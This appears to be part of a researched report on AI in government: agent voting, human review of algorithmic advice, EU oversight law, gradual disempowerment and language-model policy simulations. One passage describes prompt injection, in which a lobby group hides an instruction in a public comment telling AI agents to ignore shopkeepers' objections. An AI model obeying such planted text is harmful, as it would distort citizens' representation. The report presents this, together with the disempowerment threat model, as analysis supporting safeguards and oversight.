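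The agents could instead negotiate the whole budget, but they may agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had agents representing simulated people draft rules on AI. All 1,000 discussions ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to create disagreement, since more money for one priority means less for another. Low and colleagues found a related problem on Habermolt, where statements that appealed to every agent tended to be vague and those that specified who should do what by when tended to lose support.

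### Manipulation and privacy

Agents have an equal say when they only vote, but some have more influence than others when they negotiate. In almost 6,000 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent moved the result further towards its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most, and those using Mistral Large had the least.

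This is a problem for Hidalgo's marketplace, because citizens who chose a better negotiator would have more say over the law. The city could limit the length of messages and require everyone to use the same model. But then one company would supply every voter's representative, and all the agents would probably lean the same way.

Outsiders could also attack the agents by hiding instructions in texts the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. A lobby group might submit a comment on the parking charge with a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to ignore objections from shopkeepers. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using opinions from a British experiment on deliberation, and studied defences that include detecting the hidden instructions.

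Hidalgo proposes avoiding concentrated power by building the system like email, which no single company controls. Citizens would keep their data with a provider they trusted, and algorithms would run where the data is stored. He admits that such systems are harder to update, which could leave some voters exposed for months after somebody found a security flaw. Lavi suggests letting citizens choose which sources their agents rely on. This would keep out some planted falsehoods, though citizens who trusted only one-sided sources would get one-sided agents.

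Agents also threaten the secret ballot, because each would hold a detailed record of its owner's politics. Lavi replies that armies and banks already protect digital secrets, that people now care less about political privacy, and that they might no longer need it once power was widely shared. The first reply has some merit, but the other two overlook pressure from private individuals. An employer or a violent husband could demand to see how somebody's agent had voted, whereas today's paper ballot leaves the voter no record to show them.

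### Who writes the bills?

Hidalgo would begin by having agents vote on bills that politicians write. Politicians would keep a good deal of power, because a council that wanted to close libraries could offer a choice between closing two and closing three.

Later, he suggests, an algorithm could write laws designed to win a given level of approval. Errors in the agents' predictions would then be more dangerous, because the algorithm would tend to choose bills whose support the agents had most overestimated. Suppose it writes a thousand drafts, each with true support of 45%, and the agents' estimates are wrong by up to eight points in either direction. Some drafts will appear to have majority support, and the algorithm will pick one of those. An ordinary vote on the chosen draft would catch the mistake.

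Lechterman doubts that citizens' preferences alone are enough to make good laws. Professional politicians can call on experts, and they learn procedure, strategy and negotiation. Electing them also frees everyone else to do other work. He adds that direct democracy may favour people with more education and free time, even if everyone has an agent. The Brazilian results give this worry some support because the models predicted college-educated participants best.

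Lavi considers power the most serious obstacle, because only a central authority could set up binding votes by agents, and its leaders would have to give up their own power once the system worked. Lavi replies with a version of Pascal's wager. Nobody can adopt a system that hasn't been developed, so even a small chance of success makes it worth developing. This argument supports building and testing agents, but it doesn't give voters a reason to trust them yet.

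Hidalgo's unofficial trials would not require any politician to step aside. A city could run agents alongside its council for several years, ask a random sample of residents to vote directly on the same bills, and publish every case in which the agents, the residents and the council disagreed.

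## If AI only advises, do humans still decide?

The usual compromise is to let an AI system advise and a person decide, which works only if that person can tell good advice from bad and is free to act on that judgment. A city gets the system's forecasts, and voters can still remove whoever makes the decision. But a councillor who accepts every recommendation is only signing off on the system's choices, and one who rejects good recommendations may do more harm than the system would have done alone.

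### How advice becomes a decision

An AI system can settle much of a decision by choosing which options people see. Suppose it works out ten thousand balanced budgets and shows the council the three it ranks highest, all of which close at least two libraries. The councillors won't learn that another budget would have kept every library open by delaying the bridge. They could ask for the best budget with no library closures, but they would first have to suspect that the system had left something out.

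Reviewers also need enough time and information to disagree. The Dutch officials who handled high-risk benefit applications did not know the reasons for the scores. Procedures can also make disagreement harder. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, says staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

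Even without targets, an official who rejects recommendations could fall behind. If accepting a recommendation takes five minutes and rejecting one takes fifteen, an official who accepts forty needs 200 minutes, while one who accepts thirty and rejects ten needs 300.

Disagreeing can be risky too. If a judge releases a defendant against a program's advice and the defendant attacks somebody, reporters can point to the advice, whereas a judge who followed the advice can share the blame. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that this happened even when the program's risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to more than new information. Albright's explanation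 is that the advice made mistakes less damaging to the judges.

Elections can make judges more likely to follow harsh algorithmic advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the advice more often did little to protect the public.

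### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People with this bias may overlook problems the system fails to flag, or act on its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer.

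Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic tasks, the effect was much weaker or absent.

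*Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports three Dutch experiments, none of which found automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary.

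### What judges do with advice

Researchers have also tested advice on real court decisions in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. They calculated a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of 943 cases when the judge could not see it, and in 24.5% of 948 cases when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed a net of about one decision in eighteen. It did not make the decisions more accurate, partly because decisions based on the score alone had more errors than the judge's.

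*Man and machine* finds no evidence in court studies that judges use risk scores as a shortcut. In Virginia, a sentencing score's influence on judges weakened over time, whereas growing dependence would have strengthened it. But most of these tools are simple formulas based on a few facts. Judges may find it harder to second-guess a language model that writes persuasive reasons for each recommendation.

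Reviewers who often disagree with an AI offer no protection if they reject the wrong recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants had no advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

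Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fairer system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could still override it in favour of the applicants they preferred. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

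AI can also help judges without recommending an outcome. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and, instead of that training, a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

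In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The specific training led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. Appeal rates are only a rough measure of quality, since some people can't afford to appeal a wrong judgment.

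Judges in other countries already consult AI on their own initiative. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that a judge may not have to disclose this. They are open to independent judges choosing their own tools but worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary.

### Overriding good advice

The Wisconsin judge had good reason to reject much of the advice, but most judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city would have done better to follow the advice of a bail program. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges there overrode 18% of the program's recommendations. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one.

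A judge might override the program simply because she wants to jail fewer people, which isn't necessarily a mistake. So the researchers compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the program had chosen which 80% to release. Like the New York study, this estimate relied on lenient and strict judges seeing similar defendants.

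On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants, so their advantage probably came from facts the program did not use. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

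A court would have struggled to pick out the better judges in advance, because their backgrounds, politics and experience were similar to those of the other judges, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. But it could record every override, check what happened afterwards, and give the final say to judges who improve on the program. That would be much harder with councillors, who vote on only one budget a year.

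### Green's objection to oversight rules

Legislators often require human review without checking whether it helps. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by promising that a person will check the output. If the system then harms somebody, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

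Experiments on public attitudes lend this argument some support. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People tend to see an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's, but having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed at least part of that gap. In a smaller experiment, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as those made by a human alone. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make a system more acceptable to the public without making its decisions better.

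Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human review works, before they adopt it. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar demand. It reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also cites British child welfare experts who did correct bad advice. Because these findings differ, an agency could not assume how such a test would turn out.

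Accuracy is only one reason for human review. *Better together* (2025) describes keeping people involved as a normative and political choice that a society might make even if machines could do the overseeing. A claimant might reasonably want to put her case to a person, even if that person rarely changes the result. But the agency should not present that hearing as evidence that its system is safe.

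### A test from administrative law

A city would depend less on its reviewers if it chose carefully which tasks to delegate. Caputo's comparison with administrative agencies can help with that choice. He borrows safeguards from American law (a guiding principle, true reasons and public participation), but he also suggests that some matters may be unsuitable for delegation at all.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. In AI regulation, for example, he would let an AI system work out how risky a model must be before its developer has to run comprehensive safety tests, but an accountable person might still have to approve the threshold. A city or national government could use the same safeguards to sort three of its own tasks:

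| Question | Checking tax forms | Awarding contracts | Setting tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear principle to follow? | Yes, the tax rules | Partly, since price is clearer than quality | Rarely |
| Can overseers check the reasons? | Yes, line by line | Yes, if they can see the criteria and scores | They can check the forecasts, but not who ought to pay more |
| How can people take part? | By correcting their forms | By commenting on criteria and appealing | Through elections and public debate |
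| Suitable role for AI | Decision with later review | Recommendation | Information |

Later review is enough for tax forms only if the office responds to a successful appeal by correcting the rule for everyone, which did not happen under Robodebt. For contracts, an official should approve the selection criteria as well as the winner.

Legislatures can sometimes delegate the setting of tax rates. The requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" comes from a Supreme Court case about tariffs, *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the president to adjust import duties to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad, and the court allowed it. A parliament could similarly let a system adjust a fuel tax each month to keep prices within a set range. No such formula exists for deciding how much more the rich should pay than the poor. American courts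 also require Congress to be very explicit when it delegates major questions.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of the laws that give the agency its powers. By the same reasoning, a city should not let an AI system interpret the limits of the system's own mandate.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view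 and contest the decision.

Article 22 protects individuals, so it would cover an automated refusal of housing benefit but not an automated city budget. Its wording may change, because a separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still in the legislative process in summer 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used for public benefits, policing, migration and courts as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

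Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used to assess benefit claims. The industry federation Leaseurope gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

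Even then, neither article expressly requires evidence that the person involved improves the decisions. Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person is meaningfully involved in it, and an agency can satisfy much of Article 14 by giving a trained person the means to override the system.

### Gradual disempowerment

Advice may also become more influential over time. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The official who checks it rarely overrides it, partly because the institution discourages overrides and partly because the official has forgotten how. This did not happen with the Virginia judges, but they were still sentencing people themselves, and skills are more likely to fade when staff stop doing the work.

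*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve people partly because they need them. A state relies on workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its policies, which gives it reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of this work, neglecting people would harm the state less.

This could happen without an AI system rebelling or a politician staging a coup, because each office could have sensible reasons to replace its staff, and offices that refused might fall behind. Suppose the city has 3,000 employees, and many of them hate a new parking charge. The council hears their complaints every day, and a strike could stop the buses. If the city had only 300 employees and software ran the buses, the council could more easily ignore their complaints.

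Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy and culture in similar ways. Companies that no longer needed workers could press for laws that favored business, while workers would have less money and bargaining power to resist. They conclude that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, as people lose their influence over the systems they depend on.

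*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted. A war, an electricity shortage or strong public resistance could interrupt it. However, an interruption would not restore the skills and jobs that people had already lost.

Democracies also look after many people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners often do well because they vote. If elections keep working, people without jobs could use their votes in the same way. But elections depend on officials to count votes and on judges and police to enforce the result, and AI could replace many of these people too.

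Human participation does not always make a government responsive. Robodebt was unresponsive even though human ministers were in charge. Denmark's tax computers let people correct their returns with little involvement from officials. AI could also help citizens find errors in public accounts or write appeals.

Oil-rich states offer an imperfect test. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic, although political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to this. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If AI has a similar effect, a country would do well to strengthen its institutions before it needs fewer people to run them.

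### Keeping delegation reversible

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats the government as an employer whose agent knows things that the employer cannot easily check. The employer has to be able to take the work back if the agent performs badly, and a legal right to do so is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the work.

The city would therefore need staff who can still write a budget. Each year they could prepare a different department's budget without the system and compare it with the system's version. This would maintain their skills and might expose errors in the system's work.

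The city would also need a working alternative to the AI system, including up-to-date accounts, forms and software that do not depend on it. It could test this alternative by switching the AI system off for a week every year. If benefit payments stopped during the test, the city would have found the problem while it could still switch the system back on.

Any authority delegated to an AI system should have an expiry date. If the system's authority ended after two years unless the council voted to renew it, a distracted or deadlocked council would get its power back by doing nothing. But the councillors would have little choice but to renew if letting the authority expire left the city without a budget, so an expiry date is useful only if there is a working alternative to the system.

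Finally, the city needs control of the system and its data. Its contract should let it keep its records in a format that other software can read, refuse an update until it has tested the new version, and move to another supplier. Otherwise its supplier could cut off its decision-maker, as Victor Miller's could. Running a model on its own computers would give the city more control, but the city would have to pay for the computers and for people who understand them.

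These precautions would reduce the savings that made delegation attractive. Suppose the system would let the city cut its finance staff from 100 to 20. If the city kept 35, it would pay 15 extra salaries every year, but the council could then stop using the system and still produce a budget on time.

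## How does an AI simulation of a policy work?

A council can judge a system's forecasts only if it knows how the system produced them. Many forecasts come from a simulation, a computer model of what would happen if a government adopted a policy.

Suppose the city wants to raise its single bus fare from 2 euros to 2.50. It needs to know who would pay more, how many people would stop taking the bus, and whether residents would accept the change. Past fare rises give only rough answers. In January 2025 England's national cap on single fares rose from £2 to £3. Some people in the industry thought this had stalled growth, while others reported fewer passengers, according to routeone's *National bus fare cap in England uplift impact difficult to gauge*. West Yorkshire raised its own caps that March, and adult ticket use then fell by 7%, the West Yorkshire Combined Authority (2025) reported. But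 passenger numbers had already been falling, and a bus company blamed good weather for part of the drop.

### Four ways to simulate a fare rise

Microsimulation applies a rule to records of individual households. EUROMOD, a program the University of Essex helps develop, uses tax and benefit rules to calculate each household's new income. The European Commission uses it to estimate what reforms would cost and who would gain or lose.

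To simulate the fare rise, the city would need a survey of households' incomes and bus trips. A household that lives on 300 euros a week and makes 20 trips would pay 10 euros more, or 3.3% of its income. One that lives on 1,500 euros and makes four trips would pay 2 euros more, or 0.13%. If residents make 200,000 trips a week, the city's weekly fare revenue would rise from 400,000 to 500,000 euros.

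That calculation assumes that nobody changes their travel habits. If people took 10% fewer trips, revenue would be 450,000 euros, and the city would gain half as much as expected.

An agent-based simulation lets simulated people react, both to the policy and to one another. In the classical version, the modeller writes the rules they follow. For example, each resident might value time at 20 cents a minute and choose whichever way of travelling has the lower total cost:

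Total cost = money + 0.20 × minutes

If a resident values her time at 12 euros an hour, a 30-minute bus ride costs her 8 euros in total at the old fare and 8.50 at the new one. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs 4.30 in fuel and parking, a total of 8.30 with her time included, so the fare rise makes her switch to the car. If thousands of others also switch, traffic might lengthen the drive to 22 minutes and raise the total to 8.70. She would then go back to the bus, provided it has its own lane and isn't slowed by the traffic.

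A simulation's rules can easily leave out something important. In *Implementation of a cost-benefit analysis of Demand-Responsive Transport* (2020), more than 10% of agents switched from public transport to cars in the baseline scenario, but every agent had access to a car. The same assumption would give misleading results for a city where many households have no car.

In a language-model simulation, the modeller describes a resident to a language model and asks what that person would do, instead of writing a rule for the resident's behaviour. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a Chicago referendum with 77 agents, one for each of the city's community areas. The agents chose among 27 packages, each combining a fare of $0.75 to $1.75, a sales tax of 0.5% to 1.5%, and a charge of up to $1 on each car trip. A conventional transport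 model supplied the travel times and costs.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a package of the lowest fare, a 1% tax and a $0.50 charge on drivers won all ten rounds. It was close to the best packages by the transport model's measures. But no Chicagoans voted, so the study does not show whether residents would have made the same choice.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy instead of testing one that a city has proposed. A program tries a fare in a simulated city, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards fares that score well. Suppose weekly revenue is 400,000 euros at a fare of 2 euros, 450,000 at 2.50 and 420,000 at 3. A program scored on revenue would settle on 2.50, while one scored on passenger numbers would settle on 2 euros or less.

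Other search methods depend on the score in the same way. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for measures against political manipulation with AI. The 31 possible measures could be combined into about two billion packages. Their program repeatedly combined and altered promising packages, while a language model estimated how much harm each would prevent. The program picked a few cheap, popular measures when the researchers gave equal weight to harm prevented, cost and public support, but a long and varied list when they prioritized preventing harm.

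### From a census to a forecast

To simulate the fare rise with a language model, the city might first create 1,000 simulated residents whose ages, incomes and districts match the census. Suppose 20% of real residents are over 65 and 30% have no car. If the modeller assigns age and car ownership independently, about 6% of the simulated residents will be over 65 and have no car. The true share might be 12%, in which case the simulation would underrepresent the people a fare rise could hurt most.

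The modeller then turns each record into a persona, a short description such as "a 71-year-old widow with no car who takes the bus to hospital twice a week". A census does not record hospital visits, so the modeller must take such details from another survey or make them up. Adding detail can change the simulation's answers. When Yan and colleagues added local data on incomes, spending and reliance on public transport, the average driver charge in GPT-4o's first choices rose from $0.51 to $0.72.

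Next the modeller states the policy. Agents may respond differently to "a 25% fare rise" than to "50 cents more to pay for evening buses", even if both describe the same plan. The modeller may also tell the agents what to consider. Yan and colleagues listed disposable income, money left for non-essentials, and access to places such as shops and workplaces. If the prompt had mentioned air pollution, more agents might have voted to charge drivers.

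The language model now answers for each resident. The modeller chooses which model to use and whether to ask it for a yes or no, a ranking or a probability. When Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the package that had won every round won four out of ten, and a package with a lower sales tax won the other six.

The simulated residents described so far answer alone, as they did in the Chicago study, but a modeller can also let them affect one another. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) put language-model commuters into a traffic simulation, where they chose when to leave home after experiencing earlier delays. The results matched standard transport theory, but the researchers did not give the commuters different personas. If residents discuss the policy, the modeller also has to decide who talks to whom and for how long. Language-model agents may agree too readily,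 as they did when Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had them draft rules on AI.

The modeller must also choose how to add up the answers. They may give some residents extra weight to match the real population, and may calibrate the total against data from real people. For example, a government report found that England's £2 bus fare cap contributed to a rise of about 5% in bus travel, according to *Bus Fare Cap reaped 5% patronage rise* (Halford, 2025). If the simulated residents had predicted a 20% rise for that cap, the modeller might divide their later predictions by four, so a predicted fall of 24% for the city's new fare would become 6%. This assumes that the simulated residents exaggerate the effect of a fare rise as much as that of a cut, and that the city's real residents respond as English passengers did.

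Finally, the modeller repeats the simulation with different prompts and settings to see how much the result changes. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways. Among the real people, the correlation between the two scores was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

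One setup came very close, with a correlation of 0.24, but the correlation fell to −0.18 when Cummins raised the model's temperature from 1 to 1.5. A higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random. Cummins also reran part of a well-known study in 66 ways, and the match between the real and simulated patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Cummins could compare the simulated answers with real ones, but a city forecasting the effect of a new fare has no real answers yet, so it cannot tell which setup is most accurate. It can at least publish the whole range of results, which makes it harder for a modeller to pick the one the council would like.

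### Social digital twins

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh of the consultancy PwC tested calibration on real behaviour. They built a virtual copy of the United Arab Emirates' population during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a language model determines how each person behaves. They call this kind of copy a "social digital twin".

They wrote ten personas with different nationalities, occupations and attitudes to risk. For each date, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite a persona and a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the government's restrictions were. The model returned probabilities for six kinds of activity, such as going to work or using public transport. The researchers averaged the ten personas' answers and converted them into a forecast:

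Predicted change = α × average probability + β

They chose α and β separately for each activity, using Google's records of how much people's movements had changed from their early 2020 level. If α were 150 and β were −100 for public transport, an average probability of 0.4 would become a forecast of 40% below that level.

The researchers fitted these numbers to data from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested the twin on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. They compared it with gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points, which square each miss before averaging so that large misses count more.

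| Activity | Statistical method | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Staying at home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The twin's average error was about 21% lower than the statistical method's, but only because the statistical method did extremely badly on workplaces. Without workplaces, the average errors would be 24.9 for the statistical method and 29.4 for the twin. Koaik and colleagues also describe a simpler method for comparison, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, but they don't include its score in their results table.

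They suggest that language models predict deliberate decisions better than statistical methods do, and routines worse. That may be right, but three good results and three bad ones are not much evidence. The result for public transport, the activity closest to the city's problem, was one of the bad ones.

Without calibration, the error was 78.3. Part of that gap must come from comparing probabilities with percentage changes, which are in different units. Using several personas seemed to help, since a twin with only one persona had an error of 32.2, almost the same as the statistical method's.

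The researchers also changed the restrictions in the simulation for one day in April 2020. Cutting the strictness score from 90 to 60 lowered the predicted share of people staying at home from 93% to 73%, and raising it to 100 increased the share to 95%. These changes are in a sensible direction, but nobody knows what would have happened. Google released the model years after the pandemic began, and the prompts included the date, so the model may have drawn on training data about that period. It could not do this for a new bus fare.

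### Dutch tenants and their landlords

A tenant may want a warmer flat but oppose a renovation because of the rent, the paperwork or having to move out for a month. Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, tried to include these burdens in their personas. They had survey answers from 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands.

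Each simulated tenant received one of seven descriptions of what might put them off renovation and one of five descriptions of what they might gain from it. A "Financially Alarmed" tenant strongly expects renovation to raise rent and bills. An "Immediate Utility Seeker" cares most about comfort, health and lower energy use. The prompt also included an instruction to think about burdens, uncertainty and personal gains before answering a survey question on a scale from 1 to 5.

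The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without these additions. They also fine-tuned two small open models on 4,600 of the tenants' answers and tested them on the rest. The best average error came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had trained by rewarding answers close to the tenants' own:

| Method | Average error, in points | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
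| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 1.48 | 25% | 68% |
| With personas | 1.09 | 31% | 72% |
| With personas and reasoning | 1.03 | 31% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0.87 | 36% | 78% |
| Always answering "neutral" | 0.91 | 36% | 73% |

The researchers did not report the last row, which is calculated from the share of tenants who gave each answer. Personas cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's error by about a quarter, but a program that always chose the middle of the scale would still have had a smaller error. The fine-tuned Llama model was only slightly better than that program.

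The models did worst on answers at the ends of the scale, a serious weakness for a landlord, who most needs to know which tenants strongly object. The personas may also have included hints about some of the answers, because Xia and colleagues based them partly on patterns in the tenants' own survey responses. Newer models might do better, but predicting survey answers would still not show whether tenants would agree to a real renovation.

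### The AI Economist

A team at Salesforce and Harvard had earlier used a simulation to search for a better policy, which neither of these systems did. Their simulation, described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), did not use a language model. It had four workers who collected wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The most skilled worker earned 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Through reinforcement learning, the workers learned to maximise a score that rose with their money and fell with their effort.

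Another program, the planner, set the tax rates for seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally among the workers. It had a different score to maximise:

Score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. If a tax lowered productivity from 1,000 coins to 900 but raised equality from 0.5 to 0.7, the score (productivity times equality) would rise from 500 to 630.

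The workers and the planner learned at the same time. If the planner raised the top rate, the most skilled worker might build fewer houses, which would lower the planner's score and lead it to try a different rate. Training was unstable because each side had to keep adjusting to the other, so the researchers first let the workers learn without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%.

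Nobody told the workers to specialise, but those with low building skills learned to gather materials and sell them to better builders. Workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some periods and little in others.

Compared with having no taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Its score was 16% higher than under a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

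Tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here *G* is the weight society gives to people above a certain income, *a* describes how incomes are distributed around that level, and *e* measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. If *G* is 0.4, *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.5, the tax rate is 44%. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate falls to 29%.

The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. But in the simulation, a skilled builder facing a higher tax bought fewer materials, so poorer workers earned less too. The planner could learn to allow for this. In the later journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), it beat the formula by about 12% with four workers and 9% with ten. When the researchers also tested a simpler economy without such interactions, the planner chose almost the same taxes as the formula, so its advantage depended heavily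 on the economy they had built.

The simulated workers also acted rationally, could not hide their income and had no other country to move to. When the 2020 team paid real people to play a simplified version, the players were less cooperative than the simulated workers, and some blocked others from reaching wood and stone. The planner's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity. The researchers had removed trading to make the game easier, which may have eliminated much of the planner's advantage.

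Zheng and colleagues did not recommend their tax rates for real use. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), called its work a proof of concept. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and again reported better results than Saez's formula, but only in simulation.

### What changes with a language model

The AI Economist's assumptions were unrealistic, but a critic could read them, change one and run the simulation again. A critic could do the same with the rule that values a bus passenger's time at 20 cents a minute.

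A language model needs fewer such rules and can respond in words to things the modeller never considered. A simulated nurse might accept the higher fare if buses ran after her late shift. The city could then ask real nurses whether they agree, and perhaps find a better policy than the one it had planned to test.

But a modeller can't look up how strongly a language model's simulated pensioners will react to a fare rise, and has to infer it by changing the fare many times and comparing the answers. Yan and colleagues analysed their agents' votes in this way and found that the agents disliked taxes more than the transport model's best packages would suggest.

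Results from simulations that use language models are also harder to reproduce. A city can rerun a traditional agent-based program in ten years and get the same answer if it keeps the code, data and random numbers. It may not be able to do this with a commercial language model, because the developer can update or withdraw the model.

Hand-written rules also remain. Xia and colleagues told their models to stay neutral when information was unclear and to lean towards a negative answer when costs were clear. These are rules about how tenants behave, and because they are written in ordinary language, it is harder to predict exactly how a model will apply them.

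## How accurate are simulated citizens and simulated policies?

A simulation of the city's fare rise could predict whether a particular resident supports it, what share of all residents support it, or how many fewer bus trips people would make. Accuracy on one of these does not guarantee accuracy on the others. Each needs its own validation, which means checking the simulation's output against what real people did or what happened.

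Most of the evidence is about simulated respondents, which are language models told to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues showed that these models could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues found that the models' answers could misrepresent how opinions vary within a population and between its groups.

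### One person's answer

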